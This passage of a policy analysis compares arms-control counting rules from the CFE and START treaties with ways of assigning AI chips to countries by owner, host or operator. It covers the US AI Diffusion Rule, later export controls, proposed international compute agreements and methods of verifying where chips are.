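In its notice of withdrawal, Russia blamed NATO's enlargement, NATO's refusal to ratify the adapted treaty, and transfers of weapons, presumably to Ukraine. *Russia Formally Withdraws From CFE Treaty* (Rosa Hernández, 2023) quotes a senior American official, who replied that Russia had been failing to meet its obligations even before 2007 and had no valid legal basis for suspending the treaty.

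In the dispute over ratification, Russia has the stronger argument about Moldova. The adapted treaty itself did not mention Trans-Dniester, and Russia had removed the equipment that the treaty counts. NATO was therefore withholding ratification over soldiers and ammunition, which neither ceiling covered. NATO's case is stronger on Georgia, where Russia had signed a statement with dates for closing a base and had not clearly closed it. NATO governments also had reason to doubt Russia's new promise to respect a host's consent, because Russia still had troops in Moldova against Moldova's wishes.

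Still, the refusal largely failed to get Russian troops out. It may have hastened the 2006 agreement with Georgia, but it gave Russia a grievance that outlasted any benefit. Russia nevertheless bears more responsibility for how the treaty ended. It chose to stop inspections in 2007 when it could have kept demanding ratification, and its wars against Georgia and Ukraine made a return to the treaty impossible. Graef sees a deeper cause in the failure of Russia and the West to agree on Russia's place in Europe. That is persuasive, since few of the later disputes were about counting rules.

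### What the failure says about the two ceilings

No government cited the two-ceiling rule as its reason for leaving or for refusing to ratify. In 2007 Russia was demanding that the rule take effect, although it had resisted territorial ceilings ten years earlier. Thirty governments with very different armies had agreed on both sets of ceilings. But the parties never applied the rule, so nobody knows whether it would have worked in a dispute over a real deployment.

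The requirement that all 30 signatories ratify did more damage. It let any one of them block the treaty, and it gave NATO leverage in the dispute over Georgia and Moldova that a lower threshold would have weakened. Negotiators could have lowered the threshold without changing either ceiling.

The ceilings were also loose. In January 2002 the parties held 116,638 pieces of equipment across all five categories, about 29,000 fewer than the adapted limits allowed. A state well below its ceiling could have taken in many foreign tanks without using any of the exceptions.

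A harder problem for any host rule is deciding who the host is. Georgia could refuse consent for a Russian base in Abkhazia, but it did not govern Abkhazia, and after the 2008 war Russia recognised the region as a separate state. Russia could then claim to have the host's consent, while nearly all the other parties thought only Georgia could give it. Simonet (2025), in *The CFE Treaty Is Dead*, asks whether the treaty could still inspire a ceasefire in Ukraine. Territorial ceilings would raise the same problem in Ukraine, because Russia claims to have annexed the regions it occupies. The 1990 treaty's zones might suit a ceasefire better, since negotiators can limit the tanks between two lines on a map without agreeing whose land it is.

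## How existing rules and proposals assign AI chips to countries

No treaty limits how many AI chips a country may own or host, so governments have not had to negotiate a counting rule for them. The nearest equivalent is American export law, which restricts chips partly by the country they are going to and partly by where the company receiving them has its headquarters. In January 2025 the US government adopted numerical limits of both kinds, but it never enforced them. Whether chips are counted by location or by headquarters matters only if companies own a lot of computing power outside their home countries.

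### How much computing power foreign companies run

The most detailed evidence concerns who runs data centres, which is only a rough guide to who owns the chips. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) list 775 existing and planned data centre projects, worth about $360 billion, in 123 countries outside the United States. In 2024 they asked an AI search tool the same question about each of 193 countries, followed the links to news articles, government announcements and industry reports, and checked every entry by hand. They counted a company as the operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it.

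| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value |
|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese company, in China or abroad | 8% | 5% |
| Domestic company or government, outside China | 10% | 11% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | Negligible |
| None identified | 53% | 36% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects, but these account for nearly half of the total value. Among projects described as for AI, the American share of the value is 56 per cent.

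The 48 per cent figure is uncertain, mainly because more than a third of the value has no known operator. American companies' share is 48 per cent if they run none of that and 84 per cent if they run all of it. The data also miss some Chinese data centres, because China publishes little about them, and including these would lower the American share. The search question included the term "sovereign compute projects", so the sample may leave out many ordinary commercial data centres. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent building boom.

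Richardson and colleagues combine their result with an estimate that 54 per cent of the world's capacity is in the United States. If American companies run 48 per cent of the capacity elsewhere, the US government could claim some legal authority over about 76 per cent of the total. The 54 per cent comes from a survey of very large "hyperscale" data centres, so it may not hold for all computing power. On these figures, the share assigned to the United States would be 54 per cent under a host rule and about 76 per cent under a rule based on the operator's headquarters.

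A rule based on who owns the chips could give a third figure. The study's list of operators includes Equinix, an American company that mostly rents space and power to customers who bring their own machines. The study counts an Equinix building in Frankfurt as American-run even if German companies own all the chips in it.

Research by the Oxford Internet Institute, cited by the consultancy Deloitte, found that American and Chinese companies manage 90 per cent of all AI compute and that only 34 countries host any that is publicly available. Deloitte expects companies from other countries to double their share by 2030, to about a fifth.

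International law recognises both ways of connecting a data centre to a country. A state has jurisdiction over what happens on its territory, and it can also claim jurisdiction over its nationals abroad, including companies. The United States and China both have laws that require their companies to hand over data stored in other countries. But as Richardson and colleagues point out, a legal claim is not the same as control. Malaysia can send police to a US-run data centre on its territory, while the United States can only put pressure on the company that runs it.

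### Country caps in the AI Diffusion Rule

The American rule that came closest to a system of national accounts was the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued it in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for favoured destinations. It also covered chips made abroad with American technology, including those made for Nvidia in Taiwan.

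The rule divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 partners, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan, faced no limit on the number of chips they could have. Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, remained subject to strict controls. Every other country, including Poland and India, had a cap of 790 million units of "total processing performance" for the years 2025 to 2027.

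That unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it counts as 990 × 16, or 15,840 units. The cap therefore came to about 49,900 H100s. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts it at roughly 50,000 high-end chips. A government that gave Washington security assurances could have its cap doubled.

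BIS chose the limits so that countries could train fairly advanced models but not the most advanced ones. It planned to track each country's total by adding up the licences it granted, using the purchase orders that exporters had to submit. The count began in January 2025 and excluded chips already installed. Chips that broke down, got lost or moved elsewhere no longer counted.

Some new chips never counted against a country's cap. A buyer could import up to 26.9 million units a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Because BIS counted only licensed chips, 30 unrelated buyers in Poland could have imported 51,000 H100s in a year, more than the country's entire cap, without using any of it. Chips sent to factories and warehouses abroad didn't count either, much as the CFE treaty left out tanks still in the factory.

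### Separate limits for approved companies

Companies could also apply for one of two kinds of "validated end user" approval, which gave them their own limits. They had to meet security standards and report the chips at each site to BIS twice a year.

Universal approval was for companies based in the United States or one of the 18 partners. Carnegie Endowment (2025) names Amazon, Google and Microsoft as the sort of company it suited. With this approval a company could build data centres in most countries without a licence for each shipment, within limits that BIS set as shares of the company's total AI computing power:

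- no more than 25 per cent outside the United States and the 18 partners
- no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group
- for American companies, no more than 50 per cent outside the United States

National approval was open to companies from any country except Macau and those under an arms embargo, if their government had an arrangement with Washington. Each approved company got a separate allowance for each country where it built. That allowance rose from 633 million units (about 40,000 H100s) in early 2025 to 5.06 billion (about 320,000) in 2027.

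BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) uses the example of a "company ABC" to explain when a company's chips count against the host country's cap. While ABC has no approval, its licensed chips count against the host's cap. Once it has national approval, its chips count against its own allowance instead. Chips sent to companies with universal approval don't count against the host's cap either.

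An approved American cloud company that owns chips equivalent to two million H100s may put up to 1,000,000 of them outside the United States. Up to 500,000 of those may be outside the partner countries, with no more than 140,000 in any one non-partner country, such as Poland. To use the full 500,000, the company has to build in at least four non-partner countries, because three could hold only 420,000.

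| Who buys chips for a data centre in Poland | Limit, in H100s | Counts against Poland's cap? |
|---|---|---|
| Polish company without approval, buying 5,000 | Poland's cap of about 50,000 | Yes |
| Polish university, buying 1,000 in a year | About 1,700 a year | No |
| Polish company with national approval | 320,000 by 2027 | No |
| The American cloud company | 140,000 | No |

By 2027 the two approved companies could have had 460,000 H100s in Poland. Adding the 50,000 allowed under Poland's national cap gives 510,000, about ten times the cap, and each further approved company would have raised that total. The "country cap" limited only licensed sales to buyers that Washington had not approved, not the total computing power a country could host. The adapted CFE treaty would have counted a stationed tank against both its owner and its host, while the Diffusion Rule counted each chip against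 only one of them.

The percentage limits also let a company place more chips abroad if it built more at home. To put another 10,000 H100s in Poland, a company already at its 7 per cent limit had to add about 143,000 in total. This suited the government's aim of "keeping frontier training at home", in the words of the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

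A company's share of chips in a country can also rise without any chips moving there. If the American company scrapped 400,000 old chips in Virginia, its total would fall to 1.6 million and its Polish limit to 112,000, leaving it 28,000 over the limit. It is doubtful that this would have been a breach, because BIS wrote that a company could not "transfer or install" more than its share, and scrapping chips in Virginia would not transfer or install any in Poland.

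### Owners, operators and customers under the rule

BIS recognised that one company may own the chips in a data centre while others run the building, guard it and use the machines. It required the owner to apply for approval. If a different company operated the chips, both needed approval. The percentage limits applied to the combined chips of a company and all its parents and subsidiaries, so a company could not avoid them by setting up a subsidiary in Poland, for example.

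The American company could have leased chips from a Polish owner, though. Those chips would have counted against the owner's allowance or Poland's cap, not against the American company's 7 per cent. They would still have been counted, but BIS would have learned little from the count about who was using them.

BIS therefore added a limit on use for the most powerful models. Without its permission, an approved company could not train a model using 10^26 operations or more outside the United States and its partners. It also could not rent out machines for that purpose to a customer based outside those countries, even if the machines were in the United States. These restrictions depended on the place of training and the customer's nationality, and the chips' owner was responsible for enforcing them.

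### How the rule ended

Companies had to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department, now under President Trump, announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor, noted in a May 2026 decision that the rule was still legally in effect (GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026)). BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026.

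The Commerce Department called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive", and chip companies and several allied governments had also protested. The accounting was never tested, because BIS never refused a licence on the grounds that a country had used up its cap. The rule shows that officials could write a system that limits both countries and companies and even covers leased and broken chips, but the US government wrote it alone and the host countries had no vote.

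### Current export rules that depend on headquarters

The United States now has no general cap on chips per country, but its rules depend heavily on where a company is based. Since November 2023 it has required a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, wherever the company's data centre is. BIS introduced the requirement as Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, exporters wondered whether this older requirement had lapsed too. Guidance from 31 May 2026, summarised in Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), confirmed that it had not.

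In January 2026 BIS loosened the controls on shipments to China itself. It had previously presumed that it would refuse applications to export chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, but a notice in the Federal Register (2026) allowed case-by-case review if the exporter met certain conditions. The presumption of refusal stayed for Chinese companies' data centres in other countries, so a Chinese company could have a better chance of getting an H200 in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur.

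One of the conditions is a numerical limit based on location. According to the law firm Pillsbury, total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity shipped to customers for use in the United States. If 400,000 H200s had been shipped for use in the United States, up to 200,000 could be shipped to China and Macau combined.

The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and covers companies that rent chips abroad without owning any. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for chips going to any data centre worldwide that supplies significant computing power to companies based in arms-embargoed countries or Macau. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count together,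 so an operator can't stay below the threshold by splitting 1,000 H100s between two connected sites. The requirement applies if the exporter knows about the intended use, and it also covers chips that are reassigned to such customers after delivery. It does not apply to the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies based in the United States are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. The table shows how this works for a shipment of 10,000 H100s.

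| Data centre | Licence needed? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| In Malaysia, American owner and customers | No, but the exporter must report | Owner's headquarters |
| In Malaysia, Malaysian owner | Yes | Location |
| In Germany, German owner and customers | No | Location and headquarters |
| In Germany, subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes | Parent's headquarters |
| In Germany, German owner renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company | Yes | Customer's headquarters |

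The US government uses whichever fact about a chip best serves its purpose. It looks at location where it fears smuggling and at a company's headquarters where it fears Chinese control. It now also considers the customer, because a Chinese company can train a model on machines it neither owns nor hosts. An export regulator can combine these tests freely because it only has to decide whether to allow a shipment. Under a treaty with national ceilings, the results would have to add up to a total for each country.

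Approval of particular companies also continued in some cases after the Diffusion Rule. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* describes a rule that kept a licence requirement for one class of chips going to the United Arab Emirates but waived it when the recipient and all the users were on a list of approved entities.

A company can move its headquarters more easily than its chips. If a company in Shanghai moved its head office to Dublin, a test based only on headquarters would count its chips as Irish, wherever they were. The November rule partly addresses this by requiring data centres and exporters to check for direct or indirect ownership or control from embargoed countries. But a company can have a Chinese founder, American investors and a holding company in the Cayman Islands, and an agreement that assigned chips by owner would have to specify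 which of these determines the company's nationality.

Data centres that already supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". It is too early to know how well the rule works, and BIS is taking public comments on it until January.

### Proposals for an international agreement

Researchers have proposed international limits in some detail. Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in California, published the most complete draft agreement in November 2025, but wrote that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist.

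The proposal is for a coalition led by the United States and China, which nearly every other country would ideally join. Training runs of more than 10^24 operations would be banned, those between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. A thousand H100s at full speed would reach 10^22 operations in about three hours.

These limits apply to training runs regardless of who owns the chips or where they are, so the coalition doesn't need to decide whether an American-owned chip in Malaysia counts toward the American or the Malaysian total. It still has to know where the chips are and be able to monitor them.

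Scher and colleagues propose that member countries' intelligence agencies and domestic law enforcement find the chips. For an American-owned data centre in Malaysia, domestic law enforcement would presumably mean the Malaysian police, so the host would do much of the practical work. The United States and China would also make their own checks, because neither would trust the word of the other or of a third country. If Malaysia stayed out of the agreement, members could restrict its supply of chips and impose sanctions, and the proposal allows for disrupting dangerous projects as a last resort.

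A ban on training runs still leaves open which government is responsible for a breach. If an American company secretly trained a forbidden model in Malaysia, the other members could blame Malaysia for what happened on its territory or the United States for failing to restrain its company. An agreement could make both responsible, as the NPT does with the giver and the receiver of a nuclear weapon, but it would have to specify what each government must do to prevent a breach.

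A different approach relies on the companies that run data centres. Richardson and colleagues build on a 2024 proposal by Heim and others that cloud companies should keep records of large computing jobs, check what AI developers say about those jobs, and enforce rules on their customers. The relevant government would then be the cloud company's home government. For a Microsoft data centre in Malaysia, that would be the United States, though Richardson and colleagues expect it would have to negotiate its claims with Malaysia. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* also relies on these companies, since it would require large providers to report.

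Operators have the advantage of knowing who their customers are. But in the sample of 775 projects, American companies are the known operators of only 48 per cent of the value, so an American law on cloud companies could miss half of what is abroad. Host governments would have to cover the rest, or at least make their own operators follow similar rules.

### How to check where a chip is

Any of these systems needs evidence about individual chips. Scher and colleagues think verification is practical because advanced AI chips are expensive and specialised, only a few manufacturers make them, and the largest models require thousands of them. They propose combining sales and production records, compulsory reporting, intelligence, electricity monitoring, short-notice inspections, and tips from whistleblowers. These methods reveal different things, which affects the choice of counting rule.

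| Method | Location | Owner | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | At first delivery | First buyer | No |
| Electricity use | Yes, for large sites | No | No |
| Inspection | Yes | Only with documents | Only with access to records |
| Timing of a chip's replies | Roughly | No | No |
| Operator's customer records | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes, if customers are honest |

Inspectors can find large sites by their electricity use. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 10,000 of them draw about 14 megawatts, which a grid company would almost certainly notice. Scher and colleagues propose that governments register clusters of more than 16 H100s. A cluster of 16 draws about 22 kilowatts, roughly as much as three electric cars charging at home. For clusters that small, inspectors would need sales records or an informant.

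The most technical of these methods uses timing to estimate how far away a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its built-in secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A server in Singapore could therefore confirm that a chip had not gone to Shanghai, which is nearly 4,000 kilometres away.

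A check based on network timing could not easily confirm that a chip was in Singapore. The Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, a fast-growing data-centre hub, is across a narrow strait, and ordinary network delays are much larger than the difference in signal travel time between the two places. Timing is good enough to enforce a ban on exports to a distant country, but a host rule with separate ceilings for Singapore and Malaysia would also need inspectors or reliable records.

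The Diffusion Rule would have relied mainly on records. Approved companies had to account for their chips every February and August, including those lost, broken or resold, and report thefts in transit within 30 days. Companies with universal approval also had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. BIS could audit the records and the sites, and withdraw approval from a company that failed to comply. That is a strong threat to a company that needs American chips, but another government could not simply copy it. China could not make Microsoft share its records by threatening to withhold Nvidia's products, so a treaty between rivals would have to include the right to inspect.

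## Applying the weapons rules to foreign-owned AI chips

Research comparing AI chips with weapons has mostly drawn on the old treaties for ways to verify an agreement. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sketches a system of chip registers and location rules. *How to Catch a GPU* covers only technical feasibility and sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. Attribution has been studied much less, so applying the treaties' counting rules to chips is mostly extrapolation. An example with invented numbers helps show what each rule would do.

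### Four countries and 16 million chips

Suppose that A and B are rivals, H is A's ally and K is neutral. Together the four countries contain computing power equal to 16 million H100s. A's firms own 8 million at home, 2 million in H and 1 million in K. B's firms own 4 million at home and half a million in K. H's firms own half a million at home, and K's firms own none. There are real countries like K. In 26 countries, American companies accounted for all the data centre investment that Richardson and colleagues could link to an operator.

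If a treaty caps each country at 10 million, A is 1 million above the cap under an owner rule and 2 million below it under a host rule.

Now suppose A's firms sell their 2 million chips in H to H's firms but keep operating them under contract. A control rule for chips could count each chip against the country whose company operates it. The table shows each country's account in millions of H100-equivalents, assuming that firms operate all the other chips they own.

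| Counting rule | A | B | H | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner rule, before the sale | 11 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Owner rule, after the sale | 9 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Host rule, before and after | 8 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Control rule, before and after | 11 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Under an owner rule, the sale takes A from 1 million over the cap to 1 million under it, although A's firms still run every chip they ran before.

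### How chips differ from weapons

Chips differ from weapons in at least four ways that affect the counting rules, even if *Silicon Statecraft* (War on the Rocks, 2025) is right that rows of servers now carry as much strategic weight as military bases once did.

**Remote use.** A bomber has to fly to its target, but a customer can use a chip from another continent. Suppose B's firms rent 2 million of the chips in A. B can then use 6.5 million chips, but is still counted as having 4 million under a host rule and 4.5 million under an owner rule. This weakens the host rule most, because that rule counts chips only by location. A Carnegie Endowment (2026) article on cloud controls sets out the argument that it is inconsistent to restrict chip sales while letting the same buyers use the chips remotely. It adds that blocking only rentals outside the United States would encourage Chinese firms to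 rent from data centres inside the country.

The best objection to counting rented chips fully against B is that this would overstate B's lasting strength. In a crisis, A's government could order its firms to cut B off, and B would be back to 4.5 million the same day. But this objection doesn't work for a treaty meant to stop dangerous training runs, because B's firms keep the trained model after the rental ends.

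**Private ownership.** The owner rule is weaker for AI chips than for tanks, because an army's tanks belong to the state, while most chips belong to companies, which can move their headquarters. *The Global Compute Cartel*, by the blogger karimalmansour, connects American plans to regulate compute with "treaty shopping", in which multinationals arrange their ownership through a country to gain the protection of its investment treaties. If a firm with 3 million chips moved its head office from A to K, A's count would fall to 8 million and K's would rise to 3 million, even though no chips had moved.

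Governments have applied arms treaties to private companies before. Scher and colleagues point out that the United States passed a law in 1998 to make its companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. An agreement on chips could also list the largest owners by name and fix their nationality for the life of the agreement, much as the CFE treaty listed the members of its two groups. The list could be short at first, since *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that a basic chip registry would need reports from only six companies: Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

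**Divided roles.** Only the US president can authorise the use of an American bomb, but a chip's owner, operator and customer may come from three different countries. This weakens the control rule, because each of them controls something. It is also hard to say where control ends. An Oxford study described in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* examined who runs cloud services and who supplies their chips, and found that almost all the chips came from one maker. If the power to cut off future supplies counted as control, nearly every chip in the world would count against that maker's country.

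The treaty could choose one role. The operator is probably the best choice, since it can usually see who its customers are and stop their jobs. This works less well when a customer rents a whole building of machines and runs them itself, so then the customer should count as the operator.

**The host's power over the site.** A host can cut off a data centre's electricity or lock its staff out, which weakens the case for both the owner rule and the control rule. A Carnegie Endowment (2026) study of where to build data centres argues that even a single-digit percentage of the world's computing power would give a country leverage if it could credibly take that share offline. In the example, K hosts about 9 per cent of the chips, but an owner rule credits it with none. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) treats the same leverage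 as a risk to the United States, because moving data centres out of a country would be so expensive.

A defender of the owner rule could answer, as NATO does about the host's "second key", that a power to stop something is not a power to use it. That answer works if the host only cuts off the electricity. But if H's police seized the site, H might soon have 2 million working chips. Ukraine, by contrast, could not launch its Soviet missiles because it had no launch codes. Scher and colleagues suggest mechanisms that would let the agreement's governing council disable chips remotely, which could make seized chips useless if the host could not remove the mechanisms.

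### Counting by owner, host or operator

The case for an owner rule is that it measures what each country's firms have built, wherever they built it. The Carnegie Endowment's study partly supports this. It notes that the host does not automatically control the models trained in a foreign company's data centre and needs the company's help to keep its AI systems up to date. If the aim is to keep two rivals roughly level over many years, A's account should probably be nearer 11 million than 8 million.

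The rule assumes that an owner gives something up when it transfers a chip. An army that gives away a tank loses the use of it, but a company that sells its chips and then operates them for the buyer may lose very little. The sale also gives it cash to buy more. Companies often sell buildings and aircraft and lease them back for ordinary financial reasons, so inspectors could not treat every such sale as cheating.

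A non-transfer clause like START's would be too strict for chips, because companies sell them all the time. The agreement could instead keep counting sold chips as the seller's while the seller runs them or rents most of their capacity. That would close the gap in the example, but it would turn the owner rule into something close to a control rule.

One advantage of a host rule is that the host already has police, courts and electricity records on the spot. Konstantin Pilz, an AI computing researcher, told Transformer, an AI news site, that the more computing power a country has abroad, the less it can influence whether people use it responsibly. Some draft agreements also give duties to the host. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* would make each state responsible for the design of advanced AI chips in its territory. *An international treaty to implement a global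 compute cap* (2023) would have states report where large concentrations of hardware are and negotiate access for independent evaluators "within their borders". But a state can have these duties to report and inspect without the chips counting against its own ceiling.

Using the host rule to set ceilings assumes that the host decides what the chips do. NYU DRI's *The AI Race Beyond Chips* cites a study of 46 announced AI projects in Africa, worth $12.7 billion, which found that physical investment was growing while a few global technology firms kept control of the computing. K is in much the same position.

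With a cap of 10 million chips for every country, the host rule would also let A's firms own 29 million, with 10 million at home and 9.5 million each in H and K. Yet if they brought home the 3 million they now have abroad, A would have 11 million on its soil and be in breach, the same perverse result as with the tanks.

The host rule looks better if the main fear is that the agreement might collapse. If it did, each government would be surest of the chips it could physically reach. A could reach 8 million and K 1.5 million, regardless of who owned them.

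Of the three rules, only a control rule is unaffected by the sale in H and still counts A's foreign data centres against A. But control can be hard to prove, because public sources often don't name a data centre's operator. Inspectors with access to contracts and staff would do much better than outside researchers. Hosts might also object to a control rule, because if A had to answer for what its cloud companies did in H, it would want to see the records of their customers there. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which examines how cloud companies could help to regulate AI, warns that governments would have strong incentives to misuse such access. As one protection, it suggests confidential computing, which keeps data hidden even while a chip is processing it.

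The draft by Scher and colleagues makes each party responsible for chips "within their jurisdiction", which leaves open which of these rules applies. If all four countries read the phrase as covering both their territory and their companies abroad, A and H would both register A's 2 million chips in H. The 1.5 million foreign-owned chips in K would also appear twice, so the registers would total 19.5 million chips when only 16 million exist.

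Serial numbers would expose the duplicates, and the draft asks for them where they are available. The register it requires must list the chips' location, type, quantity and connections, but need not name their owner. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Their registry would record the chips' owner and location, which is enough to apply an owner rule or a host rule. A control rule would also require the operator's name.

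### An alliance limit

Another possibility is to copy the 1990 CFE treaty and count A and H together. Counted by owner, they have 11.5 million chips, which a joint limit of 12 million would allow. Moving chips between the two countries or selling them from one to the other would not change the total, so A would gain nothing from the sale in H.

This suits B if it expects A and H to pool their computing power in a crisis. It suits H less well, because A's firms already use 11 million of the 12 million, so H can have at most 1 million of its own unless A gives some up. The CFE treaty dealt with this by dividing each group's limit among its members.

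The limit also depends on the alliance having a fixed membership and its members acting together. The Carnegie Endowment recommends that the United States lead a coalition of democracies in building data centres, but describes the coalition as a loose network without a formal structure. It also mentions a planned French data centre venture with the United Arab Emirates, worth more than $30 billion, which would be hard to assign to one bloc. The joint total also leaves out chips that members' firms run but firms outside the alliance own. If A's firms sold their million chips in K to K's firms and kept running them, the total would fall to 10.5 million.

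### A ban on basing chips abroad

A START-style basing ban would require firms to keep their chips in their own countries. It would affect 3.5 million chips in the example, and their owners could comply in two ways:

- **Bring the chips home.** A would have 11 million, B 4.5 million, H half a million and K none.
- **Sell them to local firms.** A would have 8 million, B 4 million, H 2.5 million and K 1.5 million.

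Either way, the owner rule and the host rule would then give the same figures. These would be the original owner figures if the firms bring their chips home, and the original host figures if they sell them. The ban would therefore end the disagreement over counting, but the companies would decide which figures result. It also permits A's firms to keep operating the chips they sold.

The best argument for such a ban is that it would simplify inspection. Scher and Thiergart note that concentrating AI computing power reduces the number of governments that must cooperate. If the firms brought their chips home, inspectors would have no declared sites to visit in K.

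START's ban was a small burden for the superpowers, but A has more than a quarter of its chips abroad. If those chips use as much electricity as H100s, bringing 3 million home would require about 4.2 gigawatts of extra power. The Carnegie Endowment reports that in 2024 a large new American power project typically waited 30 months for permission to connect to the grid and another 35 months to begin operating. On-site gas turbines can save a year or more, but they have long waiting lists too. Many countries also have privacy laws that require companies to process some data locally, so foreign cloud companies there could not obey both those laws and a complete ban.

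A narrower ban might cover only training. Brookings observes that training can happen almost anywhere, whereas answering users' questions works better close to the users. But the same chips can often do both. Scher and Thiergart describe separating the two uses by connecting chips at high speed in small groups, such as 128, and allowing only a slow connection between each group and the outside. The chips could still produce text for users but could not efficiently join a large training run. In the example, A's firms could keep 3 million chips connected this way abroad and train new models only at home. Inspectors would have to check the cables regularly, because faster ones would turn the site back into a training centre.

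### Two ceilings

If chip rules followed the adapted CFE treaty in setting two ceilings, the national ceiling would limit the chips that a country's firms own anywhere, and the territorial ceiling would limit the chips inside that country. The table uses invented ceilings, again in millions.

| Country | National ceiling | Its firms own | Territorial ceiling | On its soil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 11 | 10 | 8 |
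| B | 10 | 4.5 | 10 | 4 |
| H | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| K | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |

A is 1 million chips over its national ceiling. Its firms can't avoid the problem by building in H and K, which each have room for only half a million more.

Selling all 2 million chips in H no longer works either, since it would raise H's national account to 2.5 million, above its ceiling of 1 million. Smaller sales would still work, though. A's firms could sell half a million chips to firms in H and 1 million to firms in K, then go on running all of them. A would own 9.5 million chips and still operate 11 million. Having two ceilings therefore reduces this kind of evasion but doesn't prevent it, and the size of the reduction depends on how tight the smaller countries' national ceilings are. If H had insisted on a national ceiling of 3 million, equal to its territorial one, the original sale would have been legal.

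The argument for this system is that A's firms can use the chips in H for A's benefit, while H can tax them, inspect them or shut them down. Each ceiling covers one of these powers. But negotiations would take longer, because governments would have to agree on twice as many numbers. Countries like K would also have reason to resist a low national ceiling, because it could keep them dependent on foreign firms.

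Neither ceiling covers remote customers. If B's firms rented 2 million chips in A, both of B's accounts would stay the same. To cover remote customers, an agreement would need a separate limit on use, perhaps only for very large computing jobs.

### Consent and inspection at foreign-owned sites

The adapted CFE treaty's rule of explicit host consent would work differently for data centres, because a company may have a building permit from a town and an electricity contract with a utility without the national government ever having formally agreed. If the host country had a ceiling on AI chips in its territory, its government would need to approve large sites itself, or a local decision could put the country in breach.

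An agreement should also cover what happens if the host withdraws its consent. Tanks can leave by train, but to remove the 2 million chips in H, A's firms would have to find sites elsewhere with about 2.8 gigawatts of power. Rebuilding that capacity would take far longer than the 90 days the nuclear prohibition treaty allows for removing foreign weapons, though switching the chips off would be much quicker.

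Hosting foreign-owned chips can also endanger a country, as hosting Soviet missiles endangered Cuba in 1962. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East. According to Brookings, Iranian state media said Iran had targeted the one in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations. A host therefore has good reason to ask what the chips are doing, even if they count only towards their owner's limit.

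START is a poor guide for inspections because it gave no right to inspect abroad, and satellites can't show whose model a data centre is training. The INF Treaty's arrangement suits chips much better. To visit a data centre that A's firm runs in H, B's inspectors would need H to let them into the country and the firm to let them into the building. A would need to require its firms by law to cooperate, and H would need its own agreement with B. Governments could also require a standard inspection clause in financing and operating agreements, which NYU DRI notes settle who controls a facility's capacity and data.

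The CFE treaty's inspection quotas would also be fairly easy to apply to AI chips. An inspection of a declared site would count against the owner's quota, and a search for a hidden site would count against the host's.

Scher and colleagues would go further. Under their draft, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be physically present and give written approval before any training run above 10^22 operations, so a medium-sized run in H would need officials from two other countries on site. The governing council, which would begin with only the United States and China, would also have to approve challenge inspections by consensus, so the United States could apparently block a surprise visit to an American company's data centre in a third country. The CFE treaty did not give an owner such a general veto, and a chip agreement probably shouldn't either.

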